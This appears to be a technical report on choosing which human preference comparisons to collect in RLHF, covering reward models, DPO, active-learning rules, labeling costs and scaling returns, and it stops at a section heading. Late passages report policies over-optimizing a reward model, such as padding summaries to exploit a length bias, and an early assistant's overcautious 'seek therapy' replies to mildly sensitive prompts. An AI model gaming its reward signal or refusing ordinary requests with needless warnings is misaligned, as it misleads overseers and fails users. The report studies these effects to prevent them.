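# Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Choosing Which Preferences to Collect

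## How RLHF turns preferences into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's choices. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Training on many such choices makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response people pick. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method from early work on control problems to the release of ChatGPT, which made it famous. Developers now use RLHF as one stage of post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. In other stages, the model imitates written examples or earns a reward for answers that a program can check.

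For each choice between two responses, a person has to spend time reading both. Data efficiency is how much the model improves per choice, and one way to raise it is to collect only the choices that teach the model most. Which choices those are depends on how training uses them, so we describe the training pipeline first.

In this report, a *comparison* is a prompt with two responses, and a *label* is the choice between them. The *rater* supplies the label and may be a person or a model used in place of one. The *policy* is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

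### From choices to a score

The pipeline took its standard form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting *supervised model* was the starting policy. It generated several responses to each of a further set of prompts, and the contractors ranked them. OpenAI used those rankings to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy so that its responses scored higher.

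Getting from a choice to a score takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so labels can only determine the differences between scores. Lambert treats the formula as only a useful approximation of human preference. It assumes a single scale of quality, so anything else that affects a label, such as a rater's haste or unusual taste, is modeled as chance.

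To build the reward model, engineers usually take the supervised model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and attach a small layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Suppose the reward model gives one response a 95% chance of winning. If the rater picks it, the label adds about 0.05 to the loss. If the rater picks the other one, the label adds about 3.0. The correction to the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model had placed on the loser, so a label that confirms a confident prediction changes next to nothing. Labels cost about the same to collect either way, and they are already unequal at this early point in the pipeline.

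For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all these comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They instead kept each prompt's comparisons together in one training step. Thirty-six comparisons on one prompt evidently provide much less information than 36 independent comparisons would.

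### From the score to the policy

The policy's training maximises the score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from them. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm,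 typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples a response, scores it, subtracts the penalty and adjusts the policy slightly to make responses with high net scores more likely.

Raters take no part in this step, which Ouyang and colleagues ran on prompts without human labels. The policy therefore learns about human preferences only through the labels used to train the reward model. Where those labels leave a gap, training will still push the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly.

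Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to do without a separate reward model. They start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalises. Solving that equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

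The normalising sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible response and is very expensive to estimate. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference of two scores, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

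DPO makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest updates on pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model still applies the KL penalty implicitly. DPO needs no separate reward model or sampling loop, but raters do the same work, so developers still have to choose which comparisons to send them. Some selection methods use the log-ratio in the DPO formula as a score in place of a reward model's.

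### Offline, periodic and online collection

The pipeline described so far runs once, from labels to reward model to policy, but it can run more than once. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares three schedules for collecting labels.

In *offline* RLHF, the developer collects all the labels on responses from the starting policy, fits the reward model and then trains the policy. In *periodic* RLHF, the developer pauses after each large round, samples new responses from the improved policy and collects labels on those. A round in the DeepMind experiments is 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 labels. After each round in those experiments, the reward model and the policy both restart from their initial parameters and train on all the data collected so far. In *online* RLHF, the reward model and the policy each take a small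 step after every batch of 64 labels, and the updated policy generates the responses for the next batch.

The collection schedule determines which responses get labeled. As the policy trains, its responses become unlike those of the starting policy. Offline labels don't cover these new responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate to them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, state that offline collection works if the starting policy's responses adequately cover those of the best policy, but nobody can check that in advance. Labeling *on-policy* responses, meaning responses sampled from the policy in its current state, addresses this problem. Shorter rounds of collection keep the labels closer to on-policy but require more retraining. According to Asghari and colleagues, the benefit of periodic collection grows as the rounds shrink, until the computation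 becomes onerous, and their online algorithm avoids the repeated retraining by updating the reward model and the policy in place.

In practice, developers have worked between these extremes. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one could alternate collection and training indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from supervised models. Later developers alternated between the two more often. Lambert counts five RLHF rounds in the published account of Meta's Llama 2 and reports that leading models from around 2025 went through many.

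The schedule also affects how well a developer can choose comparisons. Collecting labels in batches lets the developer use all the raters' answers so far to choose the next comparisons, which is impossible if the whole budget is sent out at once.

### Decisions left to chance or habit

A developer collecting preferences has to decide which prompt to use, which two responses to show and whether to ask for a label at all. In standard practice, developers make these decisions with hardly any thought to what the model would learn from the label.

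Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, capped the number of prompts per user at 200 and filtered out personal information. These are sensible precautions, but none of them depends on the state of the reward model. Asghari and colleagues study how to choose informative comparisons, but they go through their training prompts in random order and list prompt selection as future work.

The usual method is to sample two responses from the policy and show them to the rater. The online baseline in the DeepMind study in effect does the same, since it generates sixteen responses per prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and sends the rater one pair at random. InstructGPT's contractors ranked all of a prompt's responses together, so there was no need to choose a pair.

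Developers most often skip the decision of whether to request a label at all. Asghari and colleagues collect a label on every training prompt. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to pass over prompts whose task was very unclear, but that instruction wasn't based on what the reward model could already predict. If one response is garbled and the other is fine, any reasonable reward model can predict which one the labeler will prefer, and a developer could avoid spending money on the label.

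Instead of relying on these habits, a *selection rule*, also called an acquisition function, scores each candidate comparison and sends the highest-scoring ones to the raters. The natural baseline is *random selection*, which picks prompts or response pairs uniformly at random. It requires no scoring and is not easy to outperform.

### The contextual dueling bandit

Theorists have a ready-made frame for this problem. A *bandit* problem, named after the slot machine, is one in which a learner repeatedly picks an option with an unknown payoff and sees the payoff of that option only. In a *contextual dueling bandit* the learner sees a context, picks two options, and finds out only which of them won. Liu and colleagues translate RLHF into these terms. At round $t$ a prompt $x_t$ arrives, the learner picks responses $y_t$ and $y_t'$, and the rater's choice is a coin toss with the unknown probability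 $P(y_t \succ y_t' \mid x_t)$. The cost of the round is its *regret*:

$$R_t = P(y_t^\star \succ y_t \mid x_t) + P(y_t^\star \succ y_t' \mid x_t) - 1$$

where $y_t^\star$ is the best response to the prompt. If both responses are as good as the best one, each probability is one half and the regret is zero. If the best response would beat them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, the regret is 0.4. Adding up the rounds gives the total shortfall during learning.

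The word "bandit" has another meaning elsewhere in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues call their policy-training step a bandit environment because each episode ends once the reward model has scored one response. The dueling bandit is the right framework for questions about data because each of its rounds uses a label, whereas rounds of policy training use only computation.

How much regret matters depends on who the raters are. Liu and colleagues distinguish a service that learns from its own users, as ChatGPT does when it shows someone two answers and asks which they prefer, from a project that pays raters. Users need decent answers right away, so each poor response does harm, and the aim is to keep cumulative regret low while still learning (*explore and exploit*). With paid raters, only the final policy matters, and the aim is to find it with as few labels as possible (*best-arm identification*).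 A developer can therefore show paid raters two bad responses if comparing them is informative.

In its textbook form, the framework covers only one of the developer's decisions, which two responses to compare, because prompts come from a fixed distribution and every round returns a label. It must be extended to cover choosing prompts or deciding not to ask for a label. The framework also assumes that labels arrive one round at a time, whereas, as Rafailov and colleagues note, training on human preferences typically starts from a fixed batch collected earlier.

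### Which labels are informative

In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses its own queries. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the goal as the best model from the least data. It also notes the similarity to optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to estimate something as precisely as possible. *Sequential* experimental design plans each measurement using the results so far. Finding the best whole sequence of queries is computationally intractable in general, so in practice people choose whichever query looks best now. Theory suggests that this greedy approach can come close to the optimum. Reinforcement-learning researchers speak of *exploration*, which *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths,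 2025) defines as determining what data to collect to improve long-term performance. In RLHF, the practical question under each of these names is which comparison to send for labeling next.

Choosing the comparison whose outcome is least certain is a bad strategy, because a prediction of 0.5 can mean two things. The reward model may have been trained on too little data to predict which response raters prefer. More labels remove this *epistemic* uncertainty. Or the raters themselves may be split, or may choose at random between two equally good responses. This *aleatoric* uncertainty remains however well one knows the preferences. It is common in RLHF. For example, the contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

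A single reward model outputs one probability, which cannot separate the two. An *ensemble* can, because it consists of several reward models, or several output heads on one shared model, that all fit the existing labels but may disagree on unlabeled comparisons.

Suppose models A and B have predicted the labels so far equally well, so each is equally likely to be the one that describes the raters correctly. We can afford one more label and have three comparisons to choose from. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is the binary entropy $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The table gives each model's probability that the response named first will win.

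| Comparison | Model A | Model B | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the two predictions | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and its paraphrase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A good answer and a garbled one | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |
| A short answer and a thorough one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

With the paraphrase, both models gave the rater's choice a probability of one half, so the choice favours neither and the odds stay even. The garbled answer is no better as a test. The rater will almost surely reject it, as both models predict, and if the rater does pick it the surprise counts equally against A and B. (In real life such a surprise might suggest that both models are wrong, a possibility that an example with two hypotheses leaves out.)

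Comparing the short answer with the thorough one does help distinguish the two models. If the rater picks the short one, Bayes' rule raises the probability of model A from 0.5 to 0.9. The uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1 bit to $h(0.9) = 0.469$ bits, a gain of 0.531 bits of information. If the rater picks the thorough one, the probability of model B rises to 0.9 instead, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

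The table reaches the same figure by another route, and that route is the main contribution of Houlsby and colleagues. The information that a label $y$ on a comparison $x$ carries about the parameters $\theta$, given the data $\mathcal{D}$ so far, is

$$I[y;\theta \mid x,\mathcal{D}] = H[y \mid x,\mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x,\theta]\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the entropy that would remain if one knew the correct model. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) calls the first total uncertainty, the second aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference epistemic uncertainty. The rearrangement avoids measuring uncertainty directly over a neural network's parameters, which is impractical. Both terms concern a single yes-or-no label and can be computed from an ensemble in a few lines of code. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule Bayesian active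 learning by disagreement (BALD). Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* summarizes it as "model is uncertain, but human can give a clear answer".

What makes a label informative, then, is disagreement between credible models, and the closeness of the pair has little to do with it. The paraphrase and the short-against-thorough comparison have the same average prediction, 0.5. A rule that sends out the closest pairs cannot tell them apart, and it will happily pay for coin tosses. Houlsby and colleagues report this failure in earlier work on classification, where rules that ignore the second term keep returning to the noisiest regions of the data. (Rules built on Fisher information do favour probabilities near one half, but they weigh that against how poorly the data pin down the score gap.)

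Asghari and colleagues apply the idea with an ensemble of one hundred small heads on a shared reward model. For each of the 120 pairs, they compute the variance of the predicted probability across the heads, then send the pair with the highest variance for labeling. In the two-model example, this variance is 0 for both the paraphrase and the garbled answer and 0.16 for the contested pair, so the ranking agrees with BALD's. For one of their prompts, about whether a remark on drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment, the variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral."

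These values change as labels come in. Once a rater has chosen the short answer, model A has probability 0.9, and by the same formula a second label on that comparison is worth only 0.21 bits. The two labels together provide 0.74 bits, less than the 1.06 bits obtained by adding two separate scores. This matters when raters work in parallel and need many comparisons at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the common shortcut of scoring each candidate separately and sending the highest-scoring ones, which can fill a batch with near-copies of one informative question. BatchBALD scores the batch jointly, so overlap between candidates lowers their combined value.

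A more basic worry is that BALD may seek the wrong information. It favors comparisons that are expected to narrow down the reward model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that this can be a poor guide when the goal is good predictions on particular inputs, because the rule doesn't take into account which inputs those are. For example, BALD might favor a comparison because it would settle a disagreement between possible reward models about prompts that no user will ever send. In RLHF, the inputs that matter are the responses the policy will produce later in training, and that later policy doesn't exist yet when the comparison is chosen.

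## What preference data costs and what more of it buys

A rule for choosing comparisons saves labels, so its value depends on the price of a label and on how much the saved labels would have improved the model. Developers publish little about either. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert describes collecting this data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. The best records come from four projects that published between 2020 and 2023.

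### How many labels developers have collected

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the earliest of the four, trained OpenAI's models to summarise Reddit posts and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues report the number of prompts in the training set for InstructGPT's reward model, 33,000, but not the number of comparisons. At 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, the total must be between 198,000 and 1.19 million. Counting pairs overstates how much information a ranking provides. Nine responses can be ranked in only 362,880 ways, so the 36 pairs in a ranking carry at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. But ranking saves reading time, because the contractor reads nine responses instead of the 72 that 36 separate comparisons would require.

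*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons for an early assistant. The first 86,000 compared responses from the starting model. For the next 54,000, the language model usually generated 16 responses and a reward model picked the best. The last 22,000 compared responses from RLHF policies, which Anthropic replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. In 118,000 of the comparisons, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response. In the other 44,000, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more *harmful* response.

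*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, about fifteen times the size of the summarisation dataset from three years earlier. The batches grew as Meta took on more annotators and the annotators became faster.

According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets that a developer has released for its own models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Many new teams avoid the expense of human data by using AI raters or another group's reward model. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies now divide their budgets between human and AI feedback.

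### What a label costs

Developers often buy labels from a vendor that recruits and manages the raters. Lambert estimates that this costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and he outlines one contract of about $500,000. He presents it as an example of a smaller contract in the chapter, but as a typical one in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course. According to the chapter, the vendor typically delivers the labels in weekly batches over six weeks.

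Before the first batch, the buyer and the vendor agree on instructions, which can run to pages of priorities and corner cases. The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer discards much of the data that arrives then. By week four or five the new data should visibly improve the model, but the process doesn't always go well. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a team whose training pipeline isn't ready can't simply postpone, and may end up paying for comparisons between responses from a model it has no confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model, and no rule for selecting comparisons would have prevented that loss.

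The main expense within a contract is people's time. Stiennon and colleagues paid their labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison. Labelers first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what it seemed to mean, because ambiguities are easier to notice that way. They then read the post and recorded a preference on a nine-point scale. The training set took "thousands of labeler hours". A total of 2,000 hours would mean just under two minutes per comparison, and 5,400 hours would mean five minutes. Each summary had fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

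Chat responses are usually longer, and raters may have to do more than read them. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and held conversations that typically produced about four comparisons each. Bai and colleagues had to raise the workers' pay because the filtered models responded more slowly. Meta deliberately collected more multi-turn conversations as its project went on, so the average example grew longer from batch to batch.

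Quality control adds to the cost. At OpenAI, new labelers went through paid training, and researchers kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. About 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so researchers could compare labelers with one another. Most comparisons got a single label. Where three labelers had answered, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. Stiennon and colleagues decided that the improvement wasn't worth three times the price and spent the money on new comparisons instead.

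They also tried discarding the labels that labelers had given with low confidence, and that generally made the reward model worse. Those labels improved the model less than the confident ones did. Bai and colleagues nevertheless left out every comparison on which a crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, even after paying for those labels.

The hourly rate depends mostly on who reads and compares the responses. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news article, cites salary data compiled by Mercor, a company that places experts with AI developers. In that data, the average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, with $12 to $25 for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed professionals in medicine, law and finance. Mercor's own contractors average $111. Some advertised rates are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*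 (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed-matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Poets can earn up to $150, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

These rates cover AI training work in general. Much of the expert work is writing problems that a model gets wrong and then correcting its answer, rather than choosing between two responses. The rates also vary widely for what looks like the same work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' survey of advertised pay for roles open to US residents, found one platform offering $300 an hour in law, medicine and finance in December 2026 and another offering $24.

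Subject to that warning, the table estimates the cost to an order of magnitude. It assumes five minutes per comparison, which is consistent with the summarisation project's hours, and counts only wages. It uses the $31 average for an ordinary rater and the $111 that Mercor reports for an expert.

| Labels | Rater hours | Ordinary raters ($2.58 per label) | Experts ($9.25 per label) |
|---|---|---|---|
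| 20,000 | 1,667 | $52,000 | $185,000 |
| 200,000 | 16,667 | $517,000 | $1.85 million |
| 1,000,000 | 83,333 | $2.58 million | $9.25 million |

The estimates in the expert column are probably too low. A physicist could easily need half an hour to check two long derivations, which would raise the price to $55.50 per label, or $11.1 million for 200,000 labels. These figures exclude the vendor's margin, rater training and discarded early batches.

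Under the same assumptions, a $500,000 contract buys at most 194,000 labels from ordinary raters, or about 32,000 a week. The Google DeepMind experiments on periodic collection used rounds of a similar size, 25,600 labels. With such a contract, a developer could revise its choice of comparisons perhaps five times, and would have to choose tens of thousands at once rather than one at a time, as in the dueling bandit setting.

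Whether labels are expensive also depends on the price of the alternative, usually computation. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, added up the 2024 revenues of the major labelling companies and found that they were about 3.1 times the computing costs of that year's leading models. The comparison favours their thesis because the revenues cover every kind of annotation, while the computing costs cover only final training runs and leave out earlier research and hardware purchases.

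The two case studies assume that a human-made data point costs $100. At that price, the 140,000 training examples for the MiniMax-M1 model would have cost $14 million, compared with $500,000 for the computation. Even at $10 each, they would have cost about three times as much as the computation. But these examples are reinforcement learning tasks, and a preference label takes much less work to produce.

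Companies still spend heavily on human data. Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If prices are anywhere near these estimates, a selection rule is worth some extra computation, provided that it does prevent wasted labels.

### What the next label buys

The first tens of thousands of labels improve a model substantially. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to summaries written by Reddit users 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times as large, which had only imitated written summaries, 43% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors likewise preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although some of that improvement came from the example answers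 in its training.

After that the returns shrink. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and measured how often each model predicted the labeler's choice on comparisons it hadn't seen. Doubling the data raised this accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. Bai and colleagues also found a roughly logarithmic trend on Anthropic's data. Written as a formula, with the increase read as percentage points, the OpenAI curve is

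$$A(n) \approx A(n_0) + 1.1 \log_2\frac{n}{n_0}$$

where $A(n)$ is the accuracy after $n$ labels. A thousand more labels are worth 0.19 points to a developer who has 8,000 and 0.02 points to one who has 64,000. At $2.58 per label, going from 32,000 to 64,000 costs $83,000 and brings 1.1 points. If the curve continued, four more doublings would take the dataset to about a million labels, for another $2.5 million, and bring 4.4 points.

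The *data efficiency gain* of a selection method is the number of labels a baseline needs divided by the number the method needs for the same performance. On a logarithmic curve, a gain of 2 has the same effect as doubling the number of labels, so a developer can either halve the labeling bill at the same accuracy or gain 1.1 points of accuracy for the same bill. A small difference in accuracy between two methods can therefore represent a large difference in cost.

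A claim that a method halves the number of labels needed deserves caution, because it may rest on a difference of about one point in reward model accuracy, and measurements of that accuracy aren't much more precise than that. Ouyang and colleagues report margins of 0.4 points for the labelers whose choices were in the training data and 0.9 points for other labelers.

Inconsistency among labelers also limits how accurate a reward model can be. The summarisation labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. If they chose independently, a perfect reward model could predict at most about 83% of individual labels. The project's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, approached the accuracy of a single human.

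The gain from doubling the amount of preference data varies by dataset. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on growing portions of four public datasets, which range from 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. They used four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Gains were largest on SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling added 2.4 to 4.7% on average. On all four datasets, larger models gained less from a doubling than smaller ones. This would make sense if larger models already captured more of the information in the labels.

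These figures all come from tests on comparisons of the same kind as the training data. Shen and colleagues also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark whose tasks include chat, reasoning and safety. More data from the same source often did not improve performance on RewardBench and sometimes reduced it. They conclude that a small subset, such as 10,000 comparisons or a tenth of a dataset, is enough, and that the composition of the data may matter more than its size. In one of their examples, training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF worked better than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

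This seems to conflict with Meta's results, since its reward models were still improving at 2.9 million examples, as Shen and colleagues note. (That total includes public datasets as well as Meta's own comparisons.) But a logarithmic curve never stops rising. Each further gain just takes many more labels, which Meta could afford. Meta also kept collecting labels on responses from newer models, whereas each of the public datasets was fixed. A developer deciding whether to buy another 100,000 labels should therefore ask what they will cover, and should test the reward model on more than a held-out portion of the old data.

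Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. They flipped 30% of the labels at random, so that the rejected response counted as the winner, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. They describe the datasets as extremely robust to noise, which would favor buying many cheap labels. But the percentages make the datasets look more robust than they are, because random guessing would keep 71% of the accuracy of a reward model that peaks at 70%. The robustness is real at the upper end of the range, and it suggests that those datasets contain many more labels than the reward model needs to learn which response usually wins. At the lower end, there may be little left of what the model had learned.

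Another weakness of all these studies is that they measure the reward model, while the developer wants a better policy. Lambert calls this kind of benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A reward model can correctly predict 75% of the labels in a test set and still be wrong about the responses that the policy learns to produce.

### Why a fixed dataset loses value

One reason returns shrink is that the data is repetitive. About two thirds of the posts in the Reddit dataset are about relationships. After training on thousands of comparisons from posts about couples' quarrels, the reward model can usually predict which of two summaries a labeler will prefer, so another such comparison adds little.

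Repetition can also occur within a comparison, when the two responses are nearly the same. Shen and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair by converting both responses into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Anthropic's dataset, in which both responses came from closely related models, contained many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, a dataset generated by AI models. Shen and colleagues then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with models trained on random samples of the same size. The smallest model often did better with the dissimilar pairs, but the choice of pairs made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more.

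Discarding pairs of similar responses does little to help a developer avoid wasted labels. A good answer and a garbled one are very different, but labeling that pair is still a waste.

Collecting more labels does not fill every gap in preference data. When Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to provoke the model, they always chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from there. The resulting labels showed the reward model what to avoid, but contained almost nothing about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like after the first turn. Another 44,000 labels of the same kind would not have changed that. At one stage, Bai and colleagues found many of their policies giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Training on a larger share of prompts about helpfulness partly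 fixed this, but they thought the proper fix was to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

Even a well-designed dataset becomes outdated as the policy moves away from it. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in score was proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. Their explanation is that a small change $\delta$ to the policy alters the expected score by an amount proportional to $\delta$, while the divergence grows like $\delta^2$ because it starts at zero and can't be negative. The score therefore grows like $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. Later improvements thus take the policy disproportionately far from the responses that raters have seen.

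Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether labels on responses from newer models are more useful. They trained one policy with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, all between responses from the starting model. They trained another with identical settings and the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the starting model, the filtered model and the RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Bai and colleagues call their procedure online training, but it was periodic because they retrained new models for each round.

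This is the best evidence in the early records that a developer can get a better model from the same number of labels by changing which responses it shows to raters. However, it comes from a single pair of training runs, which also differed in their prompts for policy training because some of those prompts came from the comparisons. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their crowdworkers improved over time, which would have made the newer labels better regardless of the responses. Only a third of the mixture came from RLHF policies, so part of the advantage may have come from the filtered responses.

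Fresh comparisons become harder to label as the policy improves, because two random responses from it tend to be equally good. In Meta's later batches, the share of pairs that annotators rated as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose dramatically and the share of clear preferences fell. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted 74% of held-out labels on the starting model's responses, 70% on the filtered ones and 67% on those from RLHF policies. A developer who draws pairs at random must therefore choose between older responses, which are easier to label but which the policy no longer produces, and current ones, for which more and more labels are close to random. A selection rule could help most here, if it can find pairs of current responses that differ in ways raters care about.

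Relying on old labels can make a policy worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with those the Reddit users had written. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with more, while the predicted preference stayed high. For the most heavily optimized policies, the reward model's scores were *anti-correlated* with what people preferred. Researchers call this over-optimization.

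Suppose a response's score is the sum of its true quality and the reward model's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. A response that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average and overrated by 2. Training the policy favours high scores, whether they come from quality or error. If the policy moves to unfamiliar responses, where the typical error is twice as large, a score 4 points above average reflects, on average, only 0.8 points of quality and 3.2 points of error.

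Under these assumptions, a high score becomes a weaker sign of quality, but pursuing it never makes responses worse. Quality falls only if the error rewards something that makes responses worse. The summarisation reward model had at least one such error, a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained hard to raise its score could exploit that difference by padding its summaries.

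Bai and colleagues looked for the same effect without paying for more labels. They split 140,000 comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored the responses with both. The two scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. Larger reward models were more robust to this problem. The check can only catch errors that the two reward models don't share, and both were trained on the same crowdworkers' choices between the same kinds of responses, so the scores may have diverged from people's actual preferences earlier.

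The KL penalty limits both the damage and the improvement. Anthropic set the penalty so low that it probably had little effect, and relied on new labels instead. In each round, raters compare responses from the latest policy, including some that the reward model scores too highly. When a rater rejects one of these, the label corrects an error that the policy was about to exploit. A label on two of the starting model's responses costs about the same but can easily miss that error.

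## Theory of choosing comparisons to estimate a reward

Statisticians have long known how to choose measurements for a linear model, and most theory about choosing comparisons adapts their methods. It assumes that the score is linear:

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known numbers, the *features*, that describe a prompt and a response, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ unknown weights. A developer can get features by removing the last layer of a trained language model and using the remaining layers' output. The developer then only has to learn $\theta$ from labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first response wins with probability $p = \sigma(z^\top\theta)$, where $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ is the difference between the two responses' features.

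### The information in one comparison

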